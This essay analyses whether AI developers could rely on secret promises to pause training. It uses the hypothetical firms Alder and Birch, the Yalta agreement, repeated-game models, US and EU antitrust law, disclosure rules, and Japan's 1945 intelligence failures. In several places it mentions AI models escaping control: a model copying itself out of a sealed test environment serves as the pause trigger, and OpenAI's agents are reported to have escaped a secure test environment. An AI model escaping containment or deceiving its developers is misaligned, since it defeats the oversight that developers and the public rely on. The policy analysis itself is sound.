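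Secret promises are also harder to enforce in court. Members of the United Nations may not invoke an unregistered treaty before UN bodies, including the International Court of Justice, although the treaty remains valid and a wronged state may suspend some of its own obligations in response. Companies can normally sue over a confidential contract, but they cannot enforce a promise that the law forbids.

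A secret promise also affects the successors who inherit it. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2023) recalls that Nixon told the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that he would withdraw American forces from Taiwan in his second term. This assurance dates from the same year that Yarhi-Milo studies. The column objects that a president cannot bind successors with secret undertakings while telling them and the American people the opposite. The objection has force even if Nixon meant what he said, since he resigned before his second term ended. A company's board can likewise dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon. If Alder's signatory leaves without mentioning the letter, Birch will be relying on a promise that nobody at Alder knows about.

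Secret promises can also harm outsiders, as happened to China when the three leaders at Yalta bargained over its ports and railways. Sam Halabi, who reviewed Deeks's article favourably for the legal review journal Jotwell, cites the Sykes-Picot Agreement, which secretly divided the Ottoman Empire into British and French spheres of influence. Many people in the Middle East still take it as evidence that every Western intervention has a hidden territorial motive. If a secret deal between AI developers became public, people might also doubt the companies' later statements about safety, even the true ones.

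Secret promises can also weaken public ones. In Bils and Smith's model, the possibility of secret alliances makes public alliances less of a deterrent. If developers were known to make private agreements, a reader of Birch's published safety policy would have a similar problem, because any of those agreements might change what the policy meant. Secret promises also encourage further secrecy. Kuo finds that states press their covert partners to avoid later public pacts, so each additional secret partner gives a state more reason to keep its next agreement secret.

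### A repeated game between two developers

Without publicity or a court, only the parties' future dealings with each other can enforce the promise. Schelling explained that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy the trust needed for future agreements, which are worth more than the gain from cheating now. A small game shows how much those future dealings must matter to the parties for the promise to hold.

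Every six months, say, Alder and Birch each decide whether to hold back or race.

| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | 3 each | Alder 0, Birch 5 |
| Alder races | Alder 5, Birch 0 | 1 each |

A single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

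Now let the game continue indefinitely. Each company multiplies a payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, for every round it must wait. The factor is low if the company is impatient or doubts that there will be another round. Each company holds back until it notices that the other has raced, then races in every later round. It notices a breach with probability *q* in the round when the breach occurs.

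A company that races for one round gains 5 − 3 = 2. If its partner notices, both race from the next round on and the cheat gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 in every later round. Those losses add up to

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ).

The partner notices only with probability *q*, so holding back is at least as good as cheating if

*q* × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

Cheating for several rounds in a row leads to the same condition. The last column of the table assumes that the companies are perfectly patient and that δ is the chance of another round.

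| Share of breaches noticed each round (*q*) | Lowest δ at which restraint holds | Rounds the companies must expect |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 2 |
| Half | 0.67 | 3 |
| A quarter | 0.80 | 5 |
| A tenth | 0.91 | 11 |
| None | Never holds | – |

When rounds last six months, two companies that notice a quarter of each other's breaches can sustain a secret promise only if they expect their rivalry to last at least two and a half years. If they notice a tenth, the minimum is five and a half years.

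This result assumes there are no false alarms. If cooperation also breaks down by mistake with probability *f* in a round when both hold back, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q* − 2*f*), where *q* is now the chance that a breach ends cooperation. When *q* is a quarter, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required δ from 0.80 to 0.87. At 12.5%, no amount of patience is enough, because the partnership is too likely to collapse anyway for its future value to deter a breach.

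Secrecy also raises the discount factor needed to sustain the promise in this game. Suppose the promise were public and a breach, when noticed, caused a scandal that reduced the cheat's payoff by a further 4 in the same round. With a quarter of breaches noticed, the required discount factor would fall from 0.80 to 0.67. It would fall by the same amount if publicity instead doubled the chance of noticing a breach, because employees and journalists knew what to look for.

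Even when the discount factor is high enough to sustain restraint, racing is also an equilibrium, because each company will race if it expects the other to. The letter can help even if nobody else knows of it, by giving both companies a reason to expect restraint and a common date for starting it.

### When one breach could decide the race

The companies may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes them as being in one because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while a company that slows alone risks defeat. But a prisoner's dilemma also requires that a company do better by racing when its rival holds back. If racing alone were so dangerous that it was worth only 2 instead of 5, neither company would want to race while the other held back. A secret letter would then be enough, because the companies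 would only need to coordinate.

A little evidence supports this more hopeful version. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training, so at least one developer has found stopping alone better than carrying on. But OpenAI was responding to its own accident. Alder's letter would also require Birch to stop after an accident at Alder, when Birch's own models might seem to be working well.

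Cheating becomes much more attractive if a single breach could win a decisive lead, one so large that nothing the other company did afterwards would matter. The threat of ending cooperation then has no force against the winner. Take a discount factor of 0.9 and a partner that notices every breach. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and an ordinary breach is worth only 14: 5 at once, then 1 a round from the next round on. Now suppose that a breach also wins a decisive lead with probability *w*, and that this lead is worth 100 and replaces all later payoffs. The breach is then worth

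5 + 100*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 14 + 91*w*,

which exceeds 30 once *w* is above about 18%. If the partner notices only a quarter of breaches, 3% is enough. Each company can also do this sum for the other, and may race simply because it expects the other to.

The figure of 100 is arbitrary, and a company that feared losing control of its own model would put it much lower. But the direction of the effect matters for the letter, because a company whose model can copy itself out of a sealed environment may well think it is close to a decisive lead. The event that triggers the promise would then also make breaking it most attractive.

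### Promises that pay and promises that cost

Stalin faced no such conflict, because he wanted the territory and would have had reason to attack even if the Allies could never have noticed or punished a breach. He gained more in the game's first round by keeping the promise than by breaking it, so neither the discount factor nor the chance of detection mattered. The Americans and British also gave up little by keeping their side, since they were mostly approving Soviet gains at the expense of Japan and China.

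The other historical promises broadly follow this pattern. Italy promptly attacked Austria-Hungary, whose land it wanted, but not Germany. The United States gave up obsolete missiles in Turkey but did not go back to war for Thieu. These are only a few cases, but none shows a party making a large sacrifice to keep a secret promise.

| Promise by a developer | Effect of performing once the trigger occurs | What would hold the developer to it |
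|---|---|---|
| Tell the other company about a dangerous flaw | Small cost, and less risk of an accident that hurts both | Mostly its own interest |
| Claim an agreed payment | Gain | Its own interest |
| Make the agreed payment | Loss | A court, if the contract is lawful |
| Stop training while behind | Gain, if the leader stops too | Its own interest, as long as the leader stops |
| Stop training while ahead | Loss of the lead | Future dealings with the other company |

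Sharing a finding most resembles Stalin's promise when the finding concerns a common danger. If Alder discovers a way to make both companies' models ignore their safeguards, it gains by warning Birch, because a disaster at Birch would bring regulation to both. Alder has less reason to share a finding that gives it a commercial advantage, although OpenAI did publish its pretraining loss.

A party with a claim to payment will certainly act on the trigger, and may act before it has really occurred, whereas a party that has promised to stop may fail to act when it does occur. A private trigger is therefore harder to trust when the party declaring it stands to gain. Stalin could not have announced Germany's surrender early, but OpenAI's board could in principle have declared AGI early to cut off Microsoft's rights.

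The promise to stop while ahead matters most to people who want to slow AI development, and it is the least like Stalin's. Alder and Birch could both sign the letter sincerely, because neither knows who will be ahead when a model escapes. After an escape, the leader has the most to lose by stopping, and the company behind has strong reason to insist that it stop. The second premise fails for such a promise unless the leader fears the danger more than it values the lead, or expects to need its rival's trust for years.

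One way Schelling suggests to change these incentives is to divide a large promise into small ones. In his example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. They can pay in small alternating instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment. Alder and Birch could likewise pause for a week at a time, which would limit the gain from any one breach, but only if each could check on the other every week.

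Rivals can also exchange shares, so that each profits from the other's success, or compensate whichever gives up more. A payment from Birch might persuade Alder to give up a lead, but it would appear in both companies' accounts. Schelling notes that rivals may have to do without compensation when the payment would be evidence of illegal collusion.

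## What the law forbids rivals to agree and obliges them to disclose

Both the letter and a payment from Birch to Alder would be evidence against the two companies, because American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Governments may make secret bargains with one another, and no court had power to review the one Stalin, Roosevelt and Churchill made at Yalta. Parts of it were still legally doubtful. The Soviet Union attacked Japan eight months before their Neutrality Pact was due to expire, and the three leaders could not dispose of Chinese rights without China's consent. But Japan and China could do little except protest, whereas any paying customer of Alder could sue the company.

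### How American courts would judge the letter

Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 outlaws "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover many ordinary contracts, so courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the defendants cannot argue that it was justified.

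*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies these tests to the pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed. The companies' legal risk depends on what connects them.

| Arrangement | What connects the companies | Exposure under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself to pause | Nothing | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them when one fails a test | The auditor | Moderate, because one company's failure still reduces another's output |
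| The companies promise one another to pause | Their agreement | High, with a real risk of per se illegality |
| A law requires them to pause | The law | None |

The letter between Alder and Birch is a direct agreement, the riskiest of the four. A shared auditor would help them somewhat. Felstead (2025) suggests in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies could argue for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and its tests left no room for discretion. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually leave considerable discretion, so this argument would be hard to make today.

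Careful drafting would not easily solve the companies' problem either. Felstead points out that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defection that make a pause work would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. Alder and Birch could make their letter legally safer by removing the thirty-day deadline, but then neither would know when to complain about the other.

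Safety might not excuse an agreement among rivals. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court declined to apply the per se rule to limits on televised college football, because teams must agree on some rules to have a league at all, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers can build models without one another's agreement, so the football case is not much help to them.

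Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that follows a failed test, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the deal. That is plausible, especially for a pause as narrow as the one in the letter. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled, and they would be thinking about years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who may sue even if federal officials do not.

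The companies would also be taking a risk if they argued that training is research and not output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled before trial, so no court decided which test applied, but the government thought competitors could break the law by slowing research together.

A promise to warn a rival about a dangerous flaw carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for federal antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. Developers already have an arrangement of this general kind. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.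 Felstead observes that very few details of how it works are public. Outsiders therefore know little about what the members have promised, and withholding those details does not seem unlawful.

OpenAI's Charter clause is harder to classify. A company that stops competing by its own choice has not made an agreement, but OpenAI also said it would assist the leading project. That project would presumably have to consent, and its consent could turn the clause into an agreement to restrict output. Felstead asks whether OpenAI has already made any such agreements. The paper does not have an answer, and OpenAI has not announced any.

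### What secrecy does to the legal risk

A secret contingent commitment can break the law on the day the parties sign it. According to a Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes, "the agreement itself is what constitutes the offense", and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone acted on it. Alder and Birch could therefore be guilty even if no model ever escaped. Customers seeking damages would have a harder case, because they must show that the agreement harmed them, and a promise that never took effect probably harmed nobody.

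Secrecy makes the companies' position worse, though it is not part of the offence. A jury may infer from a hidden letter that the people who signed it thought it was illegal. The Justice Department normally brings criminal charges only for per se violations, and it would be more likely to charge executives who hid such an agreement than executives who announced one. A conviction can mean up to ten years in prison for an individual and a fine of $100 million or more for a company. Secrecy can also give customers longer to sue for damages. They usually have four years, but courts can pause that period while defendants fraudulently conceal what they did. Alder could still have to pay damages in 2036 over a letter its chief executive signed in 2026.

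Nor would a court enforce either company's promise to the other. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer of onions refused to pay, arguing that the sale was part of an illegal scheme to keep onions off the market. The Supreme Court made the buyer pay because a sale of onions at a fair price was lawful in itself. It added that courts must not grant a judgment that would enforce the very conduct the Sherman Act prohibits. An order holding Alder to its promise to Birch to stop training would be such a judgment.

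The risk of prosecution also makes the companies' future dealings with each other less valuable. In the repeated game between Alder and Birch, each company gets 3 a round when both hold back and 1 when both race. Suppose that each round of restraint also carries an expected legal cost *c*, which ends when cooperation ends. The gain from cheating once is still 2, but a cheat whose partner notices now loses only 2 − *c* in each later round. If the partner notices a share *q* of breaches, restraint holds only when

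δ ≥ 2/(2 + *q*(2 − *c*)).

If a quarter of breaches are noticed and there is no legal risk, the required discount factor is 0.80, as before. A 5% chance each round of a penalty of 20 makes *c* equal to 1 and raises the required discount factor to 0.89. Companies that are otherwise perfectly patient would then have to expect nine more rounds instead of five, or four and a half years instead of two and a half. If *c* reaches 2, neither company gains anything from the promise.

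### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after the executives endorsed slower progress, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for northern California. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

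The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order to stop it. Their complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes its central claim, that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' replies as the acceptance, and Lehane's statement about the companies' earlier cooperation as the confirmation.

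The complaint also uses the companies' legal caution against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's statement shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's shows they went ahead anyway. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Such an objection would be very unlikely to succeed, because competitors may lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

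To get any further, the plaintiffs must satisfy *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers noticed that regional telephone companies were staying out of one another's territories and alleged a conspiracy. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. Parallel conduct alone is not enough, so plaintiffs must plead facts that suggest an actual agreement. These might include private communications between the companies, or behaviour that would make no sense for a company acting alone.

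In late September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. If Anthropic had paused in the same week, the two companies would have looked just as if they were carrying out an agreement like the letter between Alder and Birch. Under *Twombly*, a customer who knew only about the pauses could not have taken a case to the stage where companies must hand over their documents.

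The plaintiffs in *Buist* have more than parallel conduct, because they can point to weeks of contact between three of the defendants, but they have difficulty showing what the companies agreed to do. The three replies to Amodei were too vague to settle that, and Altman's remark about not waiting concerned "the work of providing this confidence" about safety, which is not obviously a slowdown. It is also hard to see how slower progress could have harmed subscribers within six days, although they can seek a court order over harm that is only threatened. No ruling on whether the case could go ahead had been reported by early December.

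Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports on another recent suit, in which a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users, who said Microsoft had forced OpenAI to use only its cloud computing. The dismissal is a poor guide to how a court would treat a deal between rivals, because it concerned a deal between a supplier and its customer, which courts usually treat less strictly.

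In *Buist*, all the evidence against the companies came from their own public statements. If they had made a promise in private and kept quiet, the plaintiffs would have had nothing to file. Secrecy would have protected them only until the signed letter came out, because the letter would be direct proof of an agreement and *Twombly* would no longer block the claim.

### The dispute over an exemption

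Developers have asked the government to remove the antitrust risk. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The *Buist* complaint, filed the day after that report, states that Congress has enacted no exemption. By October, the companies were asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This went much further than Amodei's waiver for conversations, which would not have covered a promise to stop training.

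The administration used "moat-digging" to mean that the companies wanted protection from competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already doubted their sincerity in September, because they were asking for both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But the government has not ruled out all cooperation. A senior American official said that month that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

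Critics of the exemption come from opposite ends of the debate over corporate power. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly's section on monopolies, calls the request "a ruse" and proposes an interim structure for safety talks. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether a slowdown agreement should get special protection. Its summary, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), reports that almost none of them wanted Congress to write an exemption.

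The Chamber's contributors mostly trust existing law to separate real safety work from collusion. Many would like the agencies to issue guidance or answer companies' questions about specific plans. One shares some of Hanley and Rao's suspicion and recalls a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cites the engineers' case to object to any approach that weighs safety against competition, and fears that agencies would soon weigh many other social goals too.

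The critics have the stronger case against a broad exemption, because it would let the companies decide for themselves how fast to compete and would protect a self-serving slowdown as well as a prudent one. The case for guidance is strong. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Felstead hopes the agencies will use it to clarify when a pause could qualify for the rule of reason.

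None of the existing legal protections would suit a secret promise. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed plan, but the department makes both the request and its answer public. Under a 1993 law on cooperative research, partners in a joint research venture can limit their liability to actual damages if they notify the agencies, which then publish a notice. Alder and Birch would have to choose between hiding their letter and protecting themselves. A confidential government waiver might allow them to do both, but officials would then know about the promise.

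### Competition law in Europe and Britain

European law addresses a slowdown more directly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (EU) prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A prohibited agreement is void, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

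In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, at technical meetings over five years, not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The case shows that competitors can form a cartel without fixing prices. It does not settle how the Commission would treat a safety pause, because the carmakers restrained a technology that protects the public, while Alder and Birch would be restraining one that may endanger it.

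Article 101 also has an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit and restrict competition no more than necessary. A promise to warn a rival about a flaw could qualify. A promise to stop training would be harder to defend. The companies could argue that safer models count as progress, but this would probably not persuade regulators, since Europe's top competition official argued in September that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360.

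British law contains nearly the same prohibition but, unlike American law, makes criminal liability depend partly on secrecy. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years for agreeing with a competitor to limit supply or production. They commit no offence if the companies publish the arrangement before carrying it out, and they have a defence if they did not intend to hide it from customers or the competition authority. Two British chief executives who signed the letter and kept it secret might therefore go to prison. If they announced it instead, their companies could still be fined.

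### What developers must disclose

No country requires companies to reveal every promise they make to one another. Several sets of rules could still reach parts of the letter.

| Rules | Who receives the information | Would they reach the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Investors and the public | Probably, if Alder's shares are listed and it describes its plans or competition in a misleading way |
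| California's SB 53 | The public for safety policies, state officials for incidents | No, though an incident report might reveal the trigger to officials |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public for safety policies, state officials for incidents | No, with the same qualification |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | Probably, if Alder has signed the code |

American securities rules became relevant to Anthropic when it listed its shares in November 2026. A company that goes public must file any material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business as exhibits to its registration statement. It may black out terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential, but it must mark each omission. Once public, it must report any new material agreement within four business days.

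That last duty probably wouldn't cover the letter, because it applies only to enforceable agreements, and no court would enforce an illegal promise to stop training. The duty to file contracts as exhibits is worded differently, but companies that had kept the letter secret from their own boards would be unlikely to file it with a regulator.

The rules against misleading investors are more of a threat. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Alder will have to stop training in the coming year, and that stopping would cut its value by 40%. The expected loss is 2%, or $20 billion for a company worth a trillion dollars, and most investors would want to know about that. Companies may generally stay silent about such risks unless a rule requires disclosure, but what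 they do say may not mislead by omission. If Alder's prospectus promised to compete with Birch as hard as safety allowed and did not mention the letter, its shareholders could sue when the letter became public.

So far, these rules have done little to reveal hidden triggers. Microsoft was a listed company for as long as the AGI clause existed, yet the public learned of the $100 billion profit test from a leak. OpenAI has put off its own listing and has to disclose much less to the public than Anthropic does.

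The AI laws concern danger more than dealings between companies. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require a company to disclose promises it has made to a rival, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Alder could break that rule if it published one plan for responding to an escaped model while the letter committed it to another.

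SB 53 might not even cover the trigger. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but not during a test designed to provoke deception. A model that copied itself out of a sealed test environment and hurt nobody could fall outside both definitions. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a capable model can be trained with fewer. The RAISE Act works much the same way but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. If Alder did have to report an escape, New York officials would know of it weeks before the thirty days in the letter ran out, but they would have no reason to connect it with Birch.

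The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to disclose such a promise. The code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Its safety chapter requires each company to give the AI Office a framework that explains whether, and how, input from outside parties influences its decisions to develop or release a model. On any natural reading, that covers a promise to a rival that could stop all training. Signatories must also report serious security breaches within five days, and the code expressly includes cases where a model copies its own weights out. An honest signatory would therefore have to tell the AI Office about both the promise and its trigger, though the public might not learn of either.

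States have a broader duty to disclose than companies do. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN, which publishes them, but the only penalty for not registering one is that the parties cannot invoke it before UN bodies. The Charter came into force in October 1945, too late for Yalta. The Covenant of the League of Nations had a stricter rule, under which no treaty was binding until its parties had registered it. Britain was the only one of the three powers at Yalta that still belonged to the League, so on a literal reading Churchill's signature on the unregistered agreement had no binding force.

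Article 102 does not apply to companies, and it has not stopped governments from making secret promises. In August 1972, the Case-Zablocki Act required US presidents to send Congress the text of every international agreement within sixty days, in confidence if necessary. Less than three months later, Nixon gave Thieu his "absolute assurance" by letter. Congress did not see the letters until 1975, and the White House could argue that a president's statement of intent was not an agreement.

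## How outsiders could detect a hidden promise

Congress saw Nixon's letters to Thieu only after the promise in them had failed. To learn of a hidden promise sooner, outsiders must detect it, inferring that it exists without the parties' help. The fourth premise of the argument from Yalta is that few people knew of the Soviet promise and that they kept silent. Japan's experience in 1945 is a good test of this premise because no outsider had more at stake. Japan also had an embassy in Moscow, an army in Manchuria facing the Soviet border, and attachés (officers who gather military information) in several neutral capitals.

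### What Japan learned in 1945

The Soviet government itself gave the first clear sign on 5 April 1945, when Molotov told the Japanese ambassador, Naotake Sato, that it would not extend the Neutrality Pact. Hanada recounts in *The Japanese Army's Intelligence Activities against the Soviet Union as Information Warfare* that Sato pointed out to Tokyo that the pact still had a year to run, and that many Japanese leaders trusted the Soviet government to observe it until then. The notice was ambiguous, since a government might end a pact because it planned to attack or because it wanted more freedom to act.

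Japan's leaders responded by trying to win Soviet goodwill. In mid-May they agreed to seek Soviet mediation, and discussed offering leases on Port Arthur and Dairen, railways in northern Manchuria and, if necessary, the northern half of the Kurils. Roosevelt and Churchill had promised Stalin most of this, and all of the Kurils, three months earlier. The Japanese did not know about the Yalta agreement, so they could not see that the Allies had already offered him more.

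Historians disagree about whether a precise warning reached Tokyo in February. Makoto Onodera, the army attaché in Stockholm, claimed in the 1980s that Polish intelligence had told him of the Soviet promise soon after Yalta. He said he had cabled Tokyo that the Soviet Union would attack three months after Germany's surrender, but nobody has found the telegram. His wife Yuriko, who enciphered his messages, gave a similar account in her memoirs. HNN's *Tokyo knew about Soviet agreement to intervene against Japan* relies on those memoirs.

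Hanada thinks the content of Onodera's warning probably reached headquarters, and cites Eizo Hori, a wartime staff officer, who recalled that the operations section seemed to have suppressed it. Edström (2022), in *The Untold Story of Onodera Makoto's February 1945 Warning*, argues that Onodera never sent it. He went through copies of about 450 telegrams to Berlin from Karl-Heinz Krämer, a German intelligence officer who exchanged information with Onodera. Twenty touch on Yalta. On 8 February Krämer reported that the Soviet Union was ready to change its policy towards Japan, but that nobody had yet decided how it would take part in the war. That wording implies more Soviet involvement than Edström allows, but it contains no promise to attack and no date.

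Edström has the stronger case. On 21 February the General Staff told Onodera only that it was watching enemy comment suggesting that Russian policy was "taking a more positive line". That would be an odd reply if he had just reported when the Soviet Union would attack. On 30 May Onodera told an agent that Russia would probably not enter the war. After Germany's surrender, a Polish officer did warn Onodera of a Soviet declaration of war, so Onodera may have remembered a real message but misdated it by several months.

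On 14 February, three days after the Yalta signing, the former prime minister Fumimaro Konoe urged the emperor to end the war. HNN also argues that this timing can "hardly be a coincidence". But in the passages it quotes, Konoe is worried about a communist revolution in Japan and doesn't mention a Soviet attack.

Tokyo received part of the truth in February. Shimizu (2025), in *第二次世界大戦期中立国における国際情報戦*, a study of Japanese attachés in neutral countries, cites a navy file from 19 February that credits the attaché in Sweden with a report about air bases. According to the file, the Soviet Union would not declare war at once but had promised to lend the United States bases in its far east after Germany's defeat. At Yalta, Stalin had indeed agreed to the bases, but the report did not mention his far more important promise to fight Japan.

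The best warnings came from Bern. On June 5 Ichiro Nishihara, a Japanese naval officer there, cabled that the Soviet Union had declared at Yalta that it would take an active part in the war on Japan if it outlasted the war in Europe. He expected the invasion to begin at the end of August. A week later he reported 600,000 Soviet troops and 3,000 aircraft in Siberia, with another 700,000 troops and 4,000 aircraft to come from Europe. He listed the promise at Yalta among the reasons to expect an attack.

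Shimizu infers that Nishihara's information came from Allen Dulles, who ran American intelligence in Switzerland and wanted Japan to negotiate with the United States before the Soviet Union joined in. Nishihara reported talking to Dulles on the day he sent the first warning, but Shimizu found no American record of the meeting. If Shimizu is right, the fourth premise was false even for the Yalta pledge, because an American official told the enemy about the promise two months before the attack.

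Shimizu also finds a hint of what Stalin was promised. The American translation of the telegram reads that Roosevelt "appeared to be in general agreement with this plan", which Shimizu takes to mean a comprehensive deal. The words more naturally mean that Roosevelt approved of the plan, so Tokyo probably learned nothing from the telegram about Stalin's territorial gains.

### Seeing an army and knowing a promise

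Other Japanese officers knew about the same troop movements and explained them differently. When Tokyo asked Iori Mishina, a naval officer in Stockholm, about the trains heading east, he replied on 13 June that an invasion was unthinkable. He suggested the troops were winter units returning to their Siberian bases. He also thought a government planning to attack would not be criticising Japan in its propaganda.

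The historian Edward Drea argues in *Missing Intentions* (1984) that Japanese intelligence followed the Soviet build-up fairly well but misjudged what Stalin intended to do with it and when. Army estimates of the attack date ranged from the late summer of 1945 to the spring of 1946. Soviet capability was also partly a surprise. According to Katsura (2025), in *the manchurian blitzkrieg a japanese perspective*, the Japanese army in Manchuria did not foresee that the Soviet Union could move mechanised forces more than 9,000 kilometres from Europe in three months.

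The leaders in Tokyo had feared a Soviet attack for months, but they did not expect it the week it came. The prime minister's biography, quoted in Hasegawa's *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (2007), describes the attack as what they "had been afraid of and tried to avoid at any cost". On 7 August, however, the foreign minister was still pressing Sato for the Soviet reply about mediation. *The Soviet Invasion of Manchuria, 1945* (1976), a US Army thesis, describes the invasion as "fully unexpected", which is too strong for these leaders.

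The Japanese could not have learned whether Stalin had promised to attack by counting trains, because one would expect a large army in Siberia even if he had only a private plan to attack or wanted to bargain from strength. Nor could they have learned from the trains when to expect the attack. Anyone who knew the text of the promise could have estimated the date by counting two to three months from 8 May.

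Nishihara's telegrams came close to providing this, but by early June the government had in effect decided to ask Moscow to mediate. The navy minister suspected an American trick. His suspicion was reasonable, since Dulles wanted Japan to deal with Washington instead of Moscow and so would have had a motive to invent a Soviet threat. Bad information was also common. According to Shimizu's *Japan's Surrender and U.S. Intelligence Services*, American intelligence received two contradictory reports from the Vatican in January. In one, a Japanese diplomat predicted that the Allies would ask Stalin for help against Japan, while in the other his superior was confident that Stalin would keep the Neutrality Pact.

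### What could give Alder and Birch away

Alder and Birch's letter obliges them only to stop training, which requires no build-up. Outsiders would have less evidence than the Japanese did, because there would be nothing like the trains to count beforehand.

| Source | Before the trigger | After the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks to journalists | The whole promise, if one of the few who know it talks | Often only the fact that training has stopped |
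| Protected whistleblowers | The promise, but usually to officials first | The promise, and perhaps a breach of it |
| Court discovery | Little, unless an unrelated lawsuit happens to uncover it | The letter, if a judge lets a case go ahead |
| Company filings | At most a vague warning about risks | Delays or lower spending, months later |
| Leniency programmes | A full confession, if one party wants to escape | The same, and likelier once stopping becomes costly |
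| Releases, hiring and computing use | Nothing | A possible pause, but not the reason for it |

Leaks have the best record so far. Journalists obtained the profit test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft about a year after the companies agreed on it, and learned of the talks on a safety body before the talks ended. But lawyers, finance staff and several managers knew those secrets. Fewer people would know of a letter between two chief executives, and a journalist who received a copy would need someone else to confirm it.

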